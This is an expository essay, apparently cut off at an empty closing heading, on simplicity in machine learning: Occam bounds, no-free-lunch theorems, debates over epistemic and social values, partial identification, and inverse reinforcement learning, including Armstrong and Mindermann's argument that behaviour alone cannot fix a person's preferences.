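A rule whose error rate is above ε gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If ε is the bound above, e^(−εm) equals 2^(−L) × d, so a rule whose error rate exceeds its bound has a chance below 2^(−L) × d of fitting every example. The chance that at least one such rule fits is no more than the sum of these chances over all the rules in the code. A run of fair coin flips begins with a given string of length L with probability 2^(−L), and it can't begin with two different strings from the code, so the terms 2^(−L) add up to at most 1 and the total chance is at most d.

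With 10,000 examples and d = 0.05, a 100-bit rule that fits them all has an error rate of at most (69.3 + 3.0)/10,000, or 0.7 per cent. For a 1,000-bit rule the limit is 7 per cent, and above about 14,400 bits it passes 100 per cent and is useless. Requiring much more confidence, with d at one in a million, raises the limit for the 100-bit rule only to 0.8 per cent.

The bound grows with length because longer strings can encode more rules, and the more rules there are, the more likely it is that a bad one fits the examples by luck. If each adjustable number in the digit reader took 8 bits, the 144 separate detectors would need 28,800 bits, far too many for a guarantee from 10,000 examples. The shared detector would need 200 bits.

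### Anyone can choose the code

The calculation depends only on the lengths of the strings, not on what the rules do, so any code will work if someone fixes it before seeing the examples. An engineer could give the one-bit string 0 to the rule "answer 7 if the number of dark pixels is odd, and 2 otherwise", and put a 1 in front of every other rule's string. If the odd-pixel rule then fitted 10,000 examples, its error rate would be at most 0.04 per cent, a better guarantee than any sensible rule would have. It wouldn't fit them, but favouring it would barely weaken the guarantees for the other rules, because their strings would be only one bit longer.

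In 1978, Judea Pearl worked out an early connection between simplicity and credibility. Sterkenburg (2023) recounts in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that Pearl called simplicity only incidental to his results, since any collection with the same number of rules would have given the same guarantee. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann later derived a parallel result for an "anti-Occam" method, which chooses from a small set of rules that all have long descriptions. Short descriptions help only because there are few of them. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ strings of at most 100 bits, but an engineer could choose an equally small set of rules in many other ways.

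Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, finds the same admission in a standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. They present a version of the bound as a formal justification for Occam's razor, then add that no hypothesis inherently generalises better than another. They conclude that what matters is choosing the language before seeing the training data and independently of it.

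The bound holds only if the code is chosen before the examples are seen. Someone who writes the code afterwards can give a one-bit string to whichever memorised list of answers fits, which makes the bound worthless. The probability d refers to the draw of the examples, and before the draw nobody could have known which list would fit. The same applies to the curve that Ebtekar and colleagues built to pass through three known points. The curve has a guarantee if someone picked it before seeing the points, but not if they picked it because it passes through them.

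If both of the household robot's rules fit all the owner's approvals, the bound applies to both at once. The rule with the shorter string gets the better guarantee, but its string is shorter only because of how someone wrote the code.

### What an average can hide

The bound limits only a rule's average error. Suppose one digit in 1,000 is a seven with a bar through its stem, and a rule misreads every barred seven but reads all other digits correctly. Its error rate is 0.1 per cent, well within the 0.7 per cent limit for a 100-bit rule. A robot would meet the same standard if it tidied 999 rooms as its owner wished and broke up the jigsaw in the thousandth.

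The examples give some protection. A sample of 10,000 digits should contain about ten barred sevens, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000. A rule that misreads every barred seven would therefore almost certainly make mistakes on the sample. But a longer rule could get those ten right by listing them as exceptions and still misread the rest. The protection is also much weaker for rarer cases. If only one digit in 10,000 is a barred seven, there is a 37 per cent chance that the sample contains none.

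LeCun's team reported that some of their network's mistakes were on writing styles missing from the training set. If the post office used the network in a country where most people write their sevens with a bar, the training examples and the future cases would no longer come from the same source, so the bound would not apply.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The bound is useful only if the learner has found a short rule that fits the data, and the mathematics does not guarantee that such a rule exists. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no better learning method can remove this condition.

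The best-known version, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, averages over every possible labelling of the cases. In the earlier example with 20 situations, a teacher labels 12, and 256 rules fit those labels. Whatever a learner answers in the other 8 situations, it gets 4 right on average over the 256 rules. This holds for a careful learner, one that flips a coin, and one that always gives the opposite of the careful learner's answer. With ten possible labels, as in digit reading, any answer for an unseen image is right under exactly one tenth of the labellings that agree with the examples.

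Giving every labelling the same weight is a strong assumption, however. It treats each image's label as the roll of a ten-sided die, so the label of one image carries no information about the label of a nearly identical one. No one could learn to label new images under that assumption, which is why Sterkenburg calls it question-begging.

Another version of the argument does not use an average. Whatever answers a learner gives in the other 8 situations after seeing the 12 labels, one of the 256 rules gives the opposite answer in all 8. If that rule is the true one, the learner is wrong every time, while a rival that favoured this rule from the start is right every time. The general theorem is that for every learning method, there is some source of data on which it will probably do badly although another method would do well. This means that anyone who trusts a method is relying on the world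 being a certain way, though it does not mean that all methods are equally good in the actual world.

In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos used results of this kind to argue against Occam's razor. He argued that for every domain where the simpler of two hypotheses is more accurate, there is another where the more complex one is, so simplicity cannot be a sign of accuracy in general.

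Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, accept the mathematics but dispute the conclusion that no learning method has any justification. That conclusion assumes that a method takes in only data, but many standard methods also take in a model class, which the engineer supplies. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, chooses the rule in the class that makes the fewest training errors. Once the engineer has chosen a particular class, the theorem applies, and the resulting method will fail in some worlds. But the general method can still have a guarantee that, for any suitable class, it will probably find a rule almost as good as the best one in that class. This guarantee is relative to the class, so if the class contains only bad rules, the method will return a bad rule.

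### Simplicity as a means to an end

Sterkenburg bases his case for simplicity on the fact that only some classes allow such a guarantee. Whether a class does depends on its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases for which the class has a rule to match every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. Straight lines on a sheet of paper can divide the three corners of a triangle in all 8 ways, but they cannot divide any set of four points in all 16 ways, so their VC dimension is 3. If a class can match any labels, a perfect fit is no evidence that the rule will work on new cases.

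According to the central theorem of statistical learning theory, the guarantee holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, and halving the permitted gap from the best rule in the class requires about four times as many examples.

The VC dimension does not depend on how the rules are written down, so it avoids the difficulty with "grue". But it can differ from other measures of simplicity. The curves sin(ax) have only one adjustable number, a, yet their VC dimension is infinite, because some value of a will match any labels on any number of suitably placed points. The measure also applies only to whole classes, so a class of two rules counts as very simple even if both rules are extremely complicated.

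Sterkenburg argues that one should aim to have the guarantee and that having it requires keeping the model class simple in this sense, so one should keep the class simple. He calls this a means-ends argument because it justifies simplicity as a means to reliable learning. The argument does not depend on the truth being simple.

The second premise is the weaker one, as Sterkenburg says. If reliability in this sense were all that mattered, the best class would contain a single rule, and there would be nothing left to learn. A learner's error is the error of the best rule in the class plus the gap between that rule and the one the learner picked. Simplicity reduces only the gap. A digit recogniser that could only count dark pixels would have a small gap but would still read digits badly. LeCun's network suits the argument because the team's knowledge of strokes let them shrink the class without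 excluding the rules that read digits well.

Often nobody knows enough to choose one small class. Sterkenburg therefore extends the argument to large classes that an engineer divides into a ranked series of smaller ones, such as curves with one bend, then two, and so on. The learner minimises the training error plus a penalty that rises with the VC dimension of the smaller class. There is a version of the Occam bound that works the same way, for rules that get some examples wrong. It limits a rule's error rate to its training error plus

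√[(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2m].

Suppose a 100-bit rule misreads 5 per cent of 10,000 training digits and a 1,000-bit rule misreads 1 per cent. The upper limits on their error rates for new digits are 11 and 20 per cent, so the simpler rule is safer even though it fits the training data worse. If each rule's training error rate stays the same with a million digits, the limits are 5.6 and 2.9 per cent, and the complex rule is safer.

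A preference that weakens as data accumulate looks more like a strategy than a belief that the world is simple. Sterkenburg quotes Grünwald's remark that a strategy can be clever or stupid but cannot be true or false. The philosopher John Norton disagrees. He holds that appeals to simplicity are really appeals to facts about the subject, so trying straight lines before wavy ones is sensible only if the processes behind straight lines are stronger or more probable in that subject. Sterkenburg answers that, wherever the best rule lies in the ranking, the penalty ensures that the learner's error approaches the lowest possible as the data grow. A learner that only minimises training error over all the rules has no such guarantee. He concedes that he cannot prove that every method with such a guarantee must trade fit for simplicity.

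This is a good defence of having some ranking, but it does not favour one ranking over another, because every ranking comes with guarantees of the same form. Norton's objection stands on this point. An engineer who followed the argument when building the household robot would have a reason to put possible goals in order and penalise the later ones. The argument would not help the engineer decide whether satisfying the owner's wishes should come before making the room look tidy.

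Many modern networks have enough parameters to match almost any labels, so they do not form a simple class, yet they often generalise very well. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the classical theory does not explain this. He suggests that the bias in such networks comes partly from the training method.

### The case for a universal bias

Ebtekar and colleagues think a justification relative to a chosen class is incomplete, because the choice of class also needs justifying. LeCun's team could defend their choice with facts about strokes, but a general-purpose AI system gets tasks that its builders never considered. Systems with more built-in knowledge have also tended to be replaced over time. Convolutional networks beat earlier systems that relied on hand-designed features, and networks with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced them.

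Learning theory offers two ways of limiting error, and Ebtekar and colleagues argue that neither is enough for such a system. The first is to restrict the learner to a small class of rules. This prevents overfitting, in which a rule matches accidents of the examples, but the class may contain no good rule. The second is to allow every rule, including the good ones, and use a penalty to make the learner favour some rules over others. The learner may still overfit unless the penalty happens to suit the problem.

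Past experience can't supply a suitable penalty on its own, even through evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that turns any of 19 inputs into one of 19 outputs. Each day they receive a new input, and only creatures that return the same number survive. After three days, every survivor's rule is right about three inputs. But if the first generation contained every rule in equal numbers, only 1 in 19 survivors will get through the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection improves the survivors' chances on new inputs only if the first generation already leaned towards rules like "return the input". That could well happen in nature, where molecules form simple computing machinery more readily than complicated machinery.

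Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that any learner that generalises must start with a bias it did not learn. This follows from the counting and is hard to dispute. They also conclude that a general learner should start from their version of Solomonoff's prior. The counting supports this conclusion less, since many other starting biases would also have saved the creatures. The second conclusion rests on a separate argument that a learner need only compete with predictors it could have used.

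Sterkenburg would probably reject the demand for a starting point that justifies everything else. He sides with a tradition, going back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in which inquirers start from beliefs that nobody currently doubts and try to improve them. That works well for digits, because engineers share many tested beliefs about how people write, but they have far fewer about which goals will be simple for a training procedure.

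### Epistemic and social values

If the data do not determine the bias, people have to choose it, and philosophers disagree about what kinds of reasons they can have for their choice. The values in this dispute belong to the people who design a learning system, not to the finished system.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, listed simplicity among the standards for choosing a theory, along with accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope and fruitfulness. He thought these standards influence scientists' choices without dictating them. Many philosophers have since held that when the data don't settle the choice, scientists may rely on epistemic values like Kuhn's but not on moral or political ones.

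Helen Longino denies that scientific standards can be cleanly separated from political values. If accepted theories have ignored women, the seemingly neutral demand that new theories be consistent with them helps to preserve the omission. Some feminist philosophers have proposed novelty as a standard instead, and Longino argues that the choice between these standards depends partly on political commitments.

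Gabbrielle Johnson applies this argument to machine learning. One of her examples is a sleeping drug whose clinical trials ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. After it went on sale, women took doses that were too high. A single dose is simpler than two, but Johnson thinks it seemed the natural simplification only because people treated the male body as standard. A choice that seemed purely epistemic therefore had a social value built into it.

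The example shows how a preference for simplicity can hide a social assumption. The trials could not distinguish a model with one dose from a model with two, so the simpler model was adopted by default. But the example is weak evidence that simplicity always works this way. LeCun's team simplified in the same way by using one detector for every part of the image, and no comparable social assumption seems to lie behind that choice. The cases differ mainly because strokes do look much the same in different parts of an image, whereas men and women processed the drug differently.

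Ravit Dotan reaches a conclusion like Johnson's from the no-free-lunch theorems, which have the advantage of not depending on any particular historical case. She starts from the claim that accuracy cannot decide between hypotheses without assumptions about the problem. Other epistemic values, such as simplicity, would then need a justification that does not appeal to accuracy, and the theorems make it doubtful that a purely epistemic one exists. Social and other non-epistemic values are natural candidates to provide that justification.

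Sterkenburg replies that Dotan draws her conclusion too quickly. Her strong claim that all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy relies on Wolpert's uniform average, though Sterkenburg thinks her argument can do without it. His main objection is that local assumptions can fill the gap, and these are neither general virtues like simplicity nor social values. For example, LeCun's team believed that a stroke detector useful in one corner of an image would be useful in another, and they built this into the network because they wanted it to read digits accurately. A sceptic can ask what ultimately justifies that belief. But if no answer is good enough, social values can't supply one either, because that would mean they had solved the problem of induction.

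Sterkenburg nevertheless accepts much of the conclusion, because other values come in when engineers put their assumptions into practice. Gradient descent needs a measure of error that changes smoothly, so LeCun's team could not train directly on the number of misread digits. They used squared error, the square of the difference between the network's output and the right one. They also had to choose the parameters' starting values and the curves through which the network passes its results. The goal of accuracy did not determine any of these choices, and convenience influenced them. Whether mail from Buffalo represented handwriting well enough was also partly a practical judgement. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such considerations belong with the ethical and social values that Johnson has in mind.

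Choosing an error measure for convenience can also change which rule training favours. Suppose a network should output 1 in every case, and any output below 0.5 counts as a mistake. Reader X outputs 0 in one case, reader Y outputs 0.45 in two cases, and both output 1 in all the others. X makes fewer mistakes, but its total squared error is 1.0 and Y's is about 0.6, so training on squared error would favour Y.

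Sterkenburg seems right that underdetermination alone does not prove that social values determine the choice. His concession may matter more in practice, because a choice made to simplify the calculus can break a tie as effectively as a belief about the world. Deciding how much error to accept is a separate matter, and it clearly involves ethics. Johnson points out that a program for recognising human shapes can be allowed more mistakes if it switches on an office light than if it helps a self-driving car avoid collisions. Someone still has to judge whether the 0.7 per cent risk given by the Occam bound is acceptable.

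### Simplicity and good decisions

The economist Charles Manski questions an assumption that both sides of this dispute share, that the learner must end up with one hypothesis. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, call the word "simplicity" vague and say they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, adds that people who use science to set policy or treat patients need to know whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to good decisions. As far as he knows, philosophers of science have not addressed this. He criticises the economist Milton Friedman, who admitted that the choice among hypotheses that fit equally well is partly arbitrary but never explained why a scientist should choose only one.

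Manski's alternative is partial identification, which means reporting the whole range of answers that the data and some credible assumptions allow. Dominitz and Manski mention a large US government survey that 67.1 per cent of households answered in July 2025. Suppose half of those households answered yes to some question. The share of all households that would answer yes could then be anywhere from about 34 to 66 per cent, depending on what the others would have said. Asking ten times as many households would not narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same. Assuming that the silent households resemble the others reduces the range to a single figure, 50 per cent. That assumption is simple, but the survey provides no evidence for it.

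A decision-maker can then discard any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Several actions will often remain, and Dominitz and Manski say there are reasonable ways to choose among them but no single best way. A digit reader built on this principle could pass an image to a postal worker whenever the rules that fit its training data disagreed about it, and the household robot could leave the jigsaw alone and ask.

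This is an attractive way to handle a tie, but it still needs a bias. In the example with 20 situations, the 256 rules that fit disagree about every unlabelled situation, so a learner that assumed nothing else would have to ask every time. Manski's method also needs assumptions to narrow the range. Its advantage is that people can see those assumptions and how much disagreement remains.

Manski describes some arguments for simplicity in AI research as pragmatic ones about computational complexity, and quotes Sterkenburg in that discussion. This understates the means-ends argument, which is about the accuracy of predictions and sets aside the amount of computation needed. A guarantee of accuracy is a good answer to Manski's question when every mistake does equal harm, but a poor one when some mistakes do more harm than others. If misreading a barred seven did 1,000 times as much harm as any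 other mistake, a recogniser that failed only on that 0.1 per cent of digits would do about as much harm as one that got every other digit wrong.

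## Inferring a person's preferences from behaviour

A digit recogniser learns from images that someone has labelled. Nobody has a similar set of labels for everything a person wants, so some researchers try to infer those wants from what the person does. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and learns to act so that the total is high. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead starts from a person's actions and looks for a reward function that would account for them.

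A household robot could use this method to learn what its owner values. If it only copied her actions, it would do no better than she does, and it would have little guidance after she rearranged the furniture. A reward function is usually much shorter than a list of what to do in every situation, and it can still apply when the situation changes.

### Margins and noise

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assume that a person acts optimally. A policy is a complete rule for what someone does in each situation. Ng and Russell work out which reward functions would make a given policy optimal. There are a great many, including one that gives zero to everything, because every action is then equally good.

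To break the tie, Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Suppose the robot's owner leaves crisps uneaten at lunch with colleagues but eats them at home in the evening. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the margin is widest when everything she did is worth 1 and everything she declined to do is worth −1. A robot using this tie-breaker would infer that she wants to do exactly what she does. Ng and Russell also add a penalty on the size of the rewards, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes as a preference for simpler functions that are zero in most situations.

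People make mistakes, so there may be no reward function under which someone's behaviour is both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that people choose better plans more often. In their model, the probability of a plan is proportional to e^r, where r is the plan's total reward. Plans with equal rewards are equally likely, and a plan worth 2 units more than another is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over plans match the averages in the observed behaviour, such as the miles of motorway per trip, and the principle is to choose the one that favours no plan more than those averages require.

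Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles. The model learned how the drivers weighed road types, speeds, lanes and turns from a fifth of the usable trips. On the remaining trips, its most likely route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance the driver travelled, compared with 75.3 per cent for a margin method and 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

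This is good evidence that the model can predict routes, but weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted. If all 25 drivers wrongly believed that a certain bridge was slow, the model could correctly predict that they would avoid it, but would attribute this to a dislike of the bridge. The model assumes that departures from the best plan are random, which researchers call noisy rationality. A later version, maximum causal entropy, was the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning by 2022, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

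Inferring the wrong reward function does no harm for some purposes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a learner can do nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. This is enough for a robot that only has to match a competent owner, but a robot meant to help its owner with things she does badly has to know which of her actions are mistakes.

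### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and lapses. A pair fits if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person actually follows. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, so observing more of the person's actions can't help.

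In the crisps example, two situations and two actions make four possible policies. If the reward for each action in each situation is −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so for any reward function, exactly a quarter of all planners assign the owner's policy to it. Perfect knowledge of her behaviour therefore rules out none of the 81 reward functions, and each one fits that behaviour under the same number of planners.

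The general theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, is that one possible planner returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives.

The robot can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Its regret is the amount of reward by which it falls short of the best possible policy. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret any policy could have. This is because every reward function has a negative. If R is the reward function with the widest gap, G, between the best and worst policies, then a policy that falls short of the best by x under R falls short by G − x under −R. At least one of these shortfalls must be G/2 or more.

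Suppose the robot has to serve or hide the crisps on two occasions, with a reward between −1 and 1 each time. The largest possible regret is 4. If the robot flips a fair coin on each occasion, its expected regret is at most 2, and no other policy guarantees a lower limit.

### Degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity, the standard way round no-free-lunch results, does not work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Here are five of the pairs that fit the owner's behaviour.

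| Reading | What the planner does | Reward at lunch (leave / eat) | Reward in the evening (leave / eat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Leaves at lunch and eats in the evening, whatever the rewards | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
| Weak-willed | Takes the highest at lunch and the lowest in the evening | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
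| Self-denying | Takes the lowest at lunch and the highest in the evening | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three degenerate. The indifferent reading is that the owner wants nothing and acts from habit. The greedy reading is that she wants whatever she does, and the anti-greedy reading is that she always does the opposite of what she wants. A friend might suggest the other two readings. Perhaps she would rather not eat crisps but gives in when tired, or perhaps she would like them at lunch too but holds back in front of her colleagues. A helpful robot would hide the evening bowl in the former case and encourage her to eat crisps at lunch in the latter.

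A real person's policy would need a very long program, but turning that program into a degenerate pair takes only a little extra code. For the indifferent pair, the planner ignores its input and runs the policy, and the reward function always returns 0. For the greedy pair, the reward function runs the policy on the current situation and returns 1 if the action matches and 0 otherwise. The planner tries each action and picks the one with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs two more minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner. None of this extra code refers to crisps or anything else about the owner, so its length stays the same however complicated she is.

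No other pair that fits can be much shorter. Given any such pair, a fixed short program recovers the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. If that program takes a bits and the extra code takes b bits, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b,

where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity. If a + b is 200 bits and the policy takes a billion, even the shortest pair that fits can be at most 200 bits shorter than a degenerate one.

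A similar argument applies to negatives. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p treats its negative. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. A fixed program turns each pair into the other, so their complexities differ by at most the length of that program. The self-denying reading is the negative of the weak-willed one, so description length gives little basis for choosing between them, even though they call for opposite kinds of help.

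### What the proof needs from the language

The inequalities hold in any programming language for some constants, but the conclusion follows only if those constants are small. A language rigged like the one with "grue" as a basic word can make them huge. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if turning a pair into its negative or into any of the degenerate pairs adds at most c bits. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair that fits, and every pair is within c bits of its negative. They do not prove that c is small for ordinary languages, but this is hard to doubt, because finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

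Even if c is small, a simplicity prior can favour one pair over another. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, if the minus signs add 10 bits, a plain pair outweighs its negative by 1,024 to 1. A defender of Occam's razor could say that it is supposed to reject pointless double negatives, as it does in every other subject. That defence helps only if the intended pair is the plain one. In the crisps example, "highest at lunch and lowest in the evening" is exactly as long as "lowest at lunch and highest in the evening", so any small difference in weight would come from quirks of the language.

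### Is the reasonable pair longer?

The degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible length, but the intended pair could still be as short or shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately, as a conjecture, that the intended pair is considerably longer. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational. They do not define this formally, because a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

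They first point out that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of this bias, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and similar details for every other bias in every situation. The degenerate pairs need none of this, because they treat a person's choices as either never mistaken (the indifferent and greedy readings) or always mistaken (the anti-greedy reading).

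Armstrong and Mindermann next argue that this detail does not follow from the policy. In 1984, a psychologist found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If judgements about what counts as an error vary with the judge, a reasonable pair must contain information about the judge as well as the person being judged. They add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

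These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complicated, but whether it is much more complicated than the degenerate pairs depends on how much it adds to the policy. Suppose the shortest program for the owner's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, so the degenerate pairs take about 1,000,100. If the facts about which choices are errors take another 50,000 bits that no short program can extract from the policy, the reasonable pair takes 1,050,000 bits and has almost no chance. But the shortest program for her behaviour might work by representing things she wants and planning, imperfectly, to get them. A few extra instructions could then extract the reasonable pair, which might be no longer than the degenerate ones. The past failures are weak evidence against this, because nobody has had such a program to examine.

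The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and a degenerate theory could consist of an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. However, physicists can often vary the starting conditions and watch the same laws at work, whereas nobody can give a person a new reward function and keep her planner fixed. Getting the division right also matters much more for the robot than for physicists. The robot can predict the owner perfectly from her policy alone, but it needs to separate the planner from the reward function to know which of her tendencies to serve and which to correct. The conjecture is plausible but unproved, and the near-tie between a pair and its negative does not depend on it.

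### Other measures of simplicity

One reply is to keep Occam's razor but measure complexity differently. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding either the running time or its logarithm to the length of the program. The indifferent pair still has low complexity under both measures, because its planner ignores the reward function and takes about as long as the policy alone. The greedy pair would be slow if it ran the policy again for every possible action, but a planner that can read the reward function's code can recognise the extra code, unpack the policy and run it once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof of this result.

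Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude those pairs but allow mixtures of them. For example, the owner could act purely from habit at lunch and be rewarded for whatever she does in the evening.

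These variations on Kolmogorov complexity differ from the penalties engineers use in practice, such as a penalty on large parameters. Introducing a repost of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says the proof does not clearly extend to such penalties, though he thinks it suggests they would fail too.

### Priors on agents

A different reply is that a goal should count as someone's only if they are good at achieving it. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure of this. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g bits if there are a utility function U, which ranks outcomes much as a reward function does, and a set of beliefs such that every policy π′ that achieves at least as much U satisfies

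C(π′) ≥ C(U) + B + g.

Here C is the length of a description and B is a penalty for the beliefs. If "win at chess" takes 2,000 bits to describe and the shortest program that wins as often takes 50,000, then g is 48,000 bits minus B.

This test eliminates all three degenerate pairs. The greedy pair's reward function contains the policy, so describing the goal is no shorter than describing the policy. If the reward is always zero, the shortest possible policy does as well as the owner's. Under the anti-greedy reward function, nearly any short policy does better than hers. The test also distinguishes a goal from its negative, since a strong chess player's policy does very badly when the goal is to lose.

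This criterion assumes that people's values are the goals they pursue effectively. That assumption doesn't come from the data, even though how much a policy achieves is a fact about the policy, and it gives little weight to wishes that people repeatedly fail to act on. A comment on Armstrong's post proposes a similar test, which looks for a simple reward function and a planner that pursues it effectively, but adds that such tests tend to pick out simple instrumental goals. For instance, many people are good at getting money, and "get money" is shorter to describe than the things they want it for.

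A related idea is to favour planners that would earn a high average reward across many reward functions, because evolution would tend to produce them. If all 81 reward functions are equally likely, the greedy planner earns an average of 8/9 over the two situations and the anti-greedy planner earns −8/9. The indifferent, weak-willed and self-denying planners all average zero. This prior rejects the anti-greedy reading, but it also favours the greedy reading over both readings a friend might suggest, so the robot would treat everything the owner does as what she wants.

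### What people say and how they decide

The owner could also tell the robot that she wishes she ate fewer crisps. But a policy covers speech as well as other actions, so the degenerate pairs fit everything she says. Under the indifferent reading, she says it out of habit, and under the greedy reading, saying it earns a reward. The robot can use the sentence as evidence of what she wants only if it assumes that she knows her own wishes and reports them honestly. This assumption is often reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's answers about their values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

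Asking her also requires some idea of which questions matter. Soares imagines a system that spends a week asking its operators about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether human-shaped things need brains, the operators have long since lost interest.

If the owner also hides the bag from herself and avoids the snack aisle, a defender of simplicity could reply that her wish is the shortest explanation of what she says and does. On this view, the criterion can be found in the data. The reply would work if her wishes are part of the shortest program for her behaviour, but whether they are is the same unsettled question as whether the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones.

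Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can distinguish between explanations that fit her actions equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice has a full house that loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds the other two tens. Bob has bet very confidently, and Alice calls rather than folding. She may want the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If she calculates her chances of winning from the cards and calls because they are above one half, she wants to win, but if she judges them from Bob's behaviour and calls because they are below one half, she wants to lose.

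This adds information, but someone still has to establish that a particular quantity in Alice's head represents her chance of winning. Even a complete description of an agent's workings may not reveal its preferences. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, then presses a different button until the outsider presses X again. Pressing X might be like coercive brain surgery on an agent that wants to press the first button, or like freeing an agent that always wanted to press the second. It might also change which button the agent enjoys pressing. But an agent this simple may have no preferences to discover, so the example is only a rough guide to people.

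### Watching in more than one environment

Another approach learns more from behaviour by changing the conditions in which a person acts. Some ambiguity about the person's rewards is usually harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change which policies are best. A second kind arises because a single environment reveals only some preferences. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner can remove the second kind by choosing the environments in which it watches an agent. If it can choose freely how actions lead from one situation to another, it needs only a few experiments to recover the reward function as fully as theory allows.

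In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents whose choices are noisy in a known way. They show that a learner can recover the reward function up to a constant by watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, which determine how much less later rewards count.

Counting equations shows why it helps to watch an agent under two different discount factors. With 10 situations and 4 actions in each, the probabilities of the agent's actions under one discount factor give 40 equations. There are 50 unknowns, made up of the 40 rewards and the expected future reward from each of the 10 situations. A second discount factor adds 40 equations but only 10 unknowns, for a total of 80 equations and 60 unknowns. If enough of the equations are independent, they determine the rewards up to a constant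 added to every reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this kind of identification that is easy to check. It also describes cases in which a learner that can't identify the reward function can still train an optimal agent for a new environment.

All of these results assume the planner is known. If the owner is noisily rational, watching her in different kitchens and at different times of day can reveal what she wants. If she might be weak-willed or self-denying, her behaviour across all those conditions is still only a longer policy, and every reward function can be paired with some planner that produces that behaviour. The extra environments help choose between reward functions only after someone has assumed how she plans.

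### Normative assumptions

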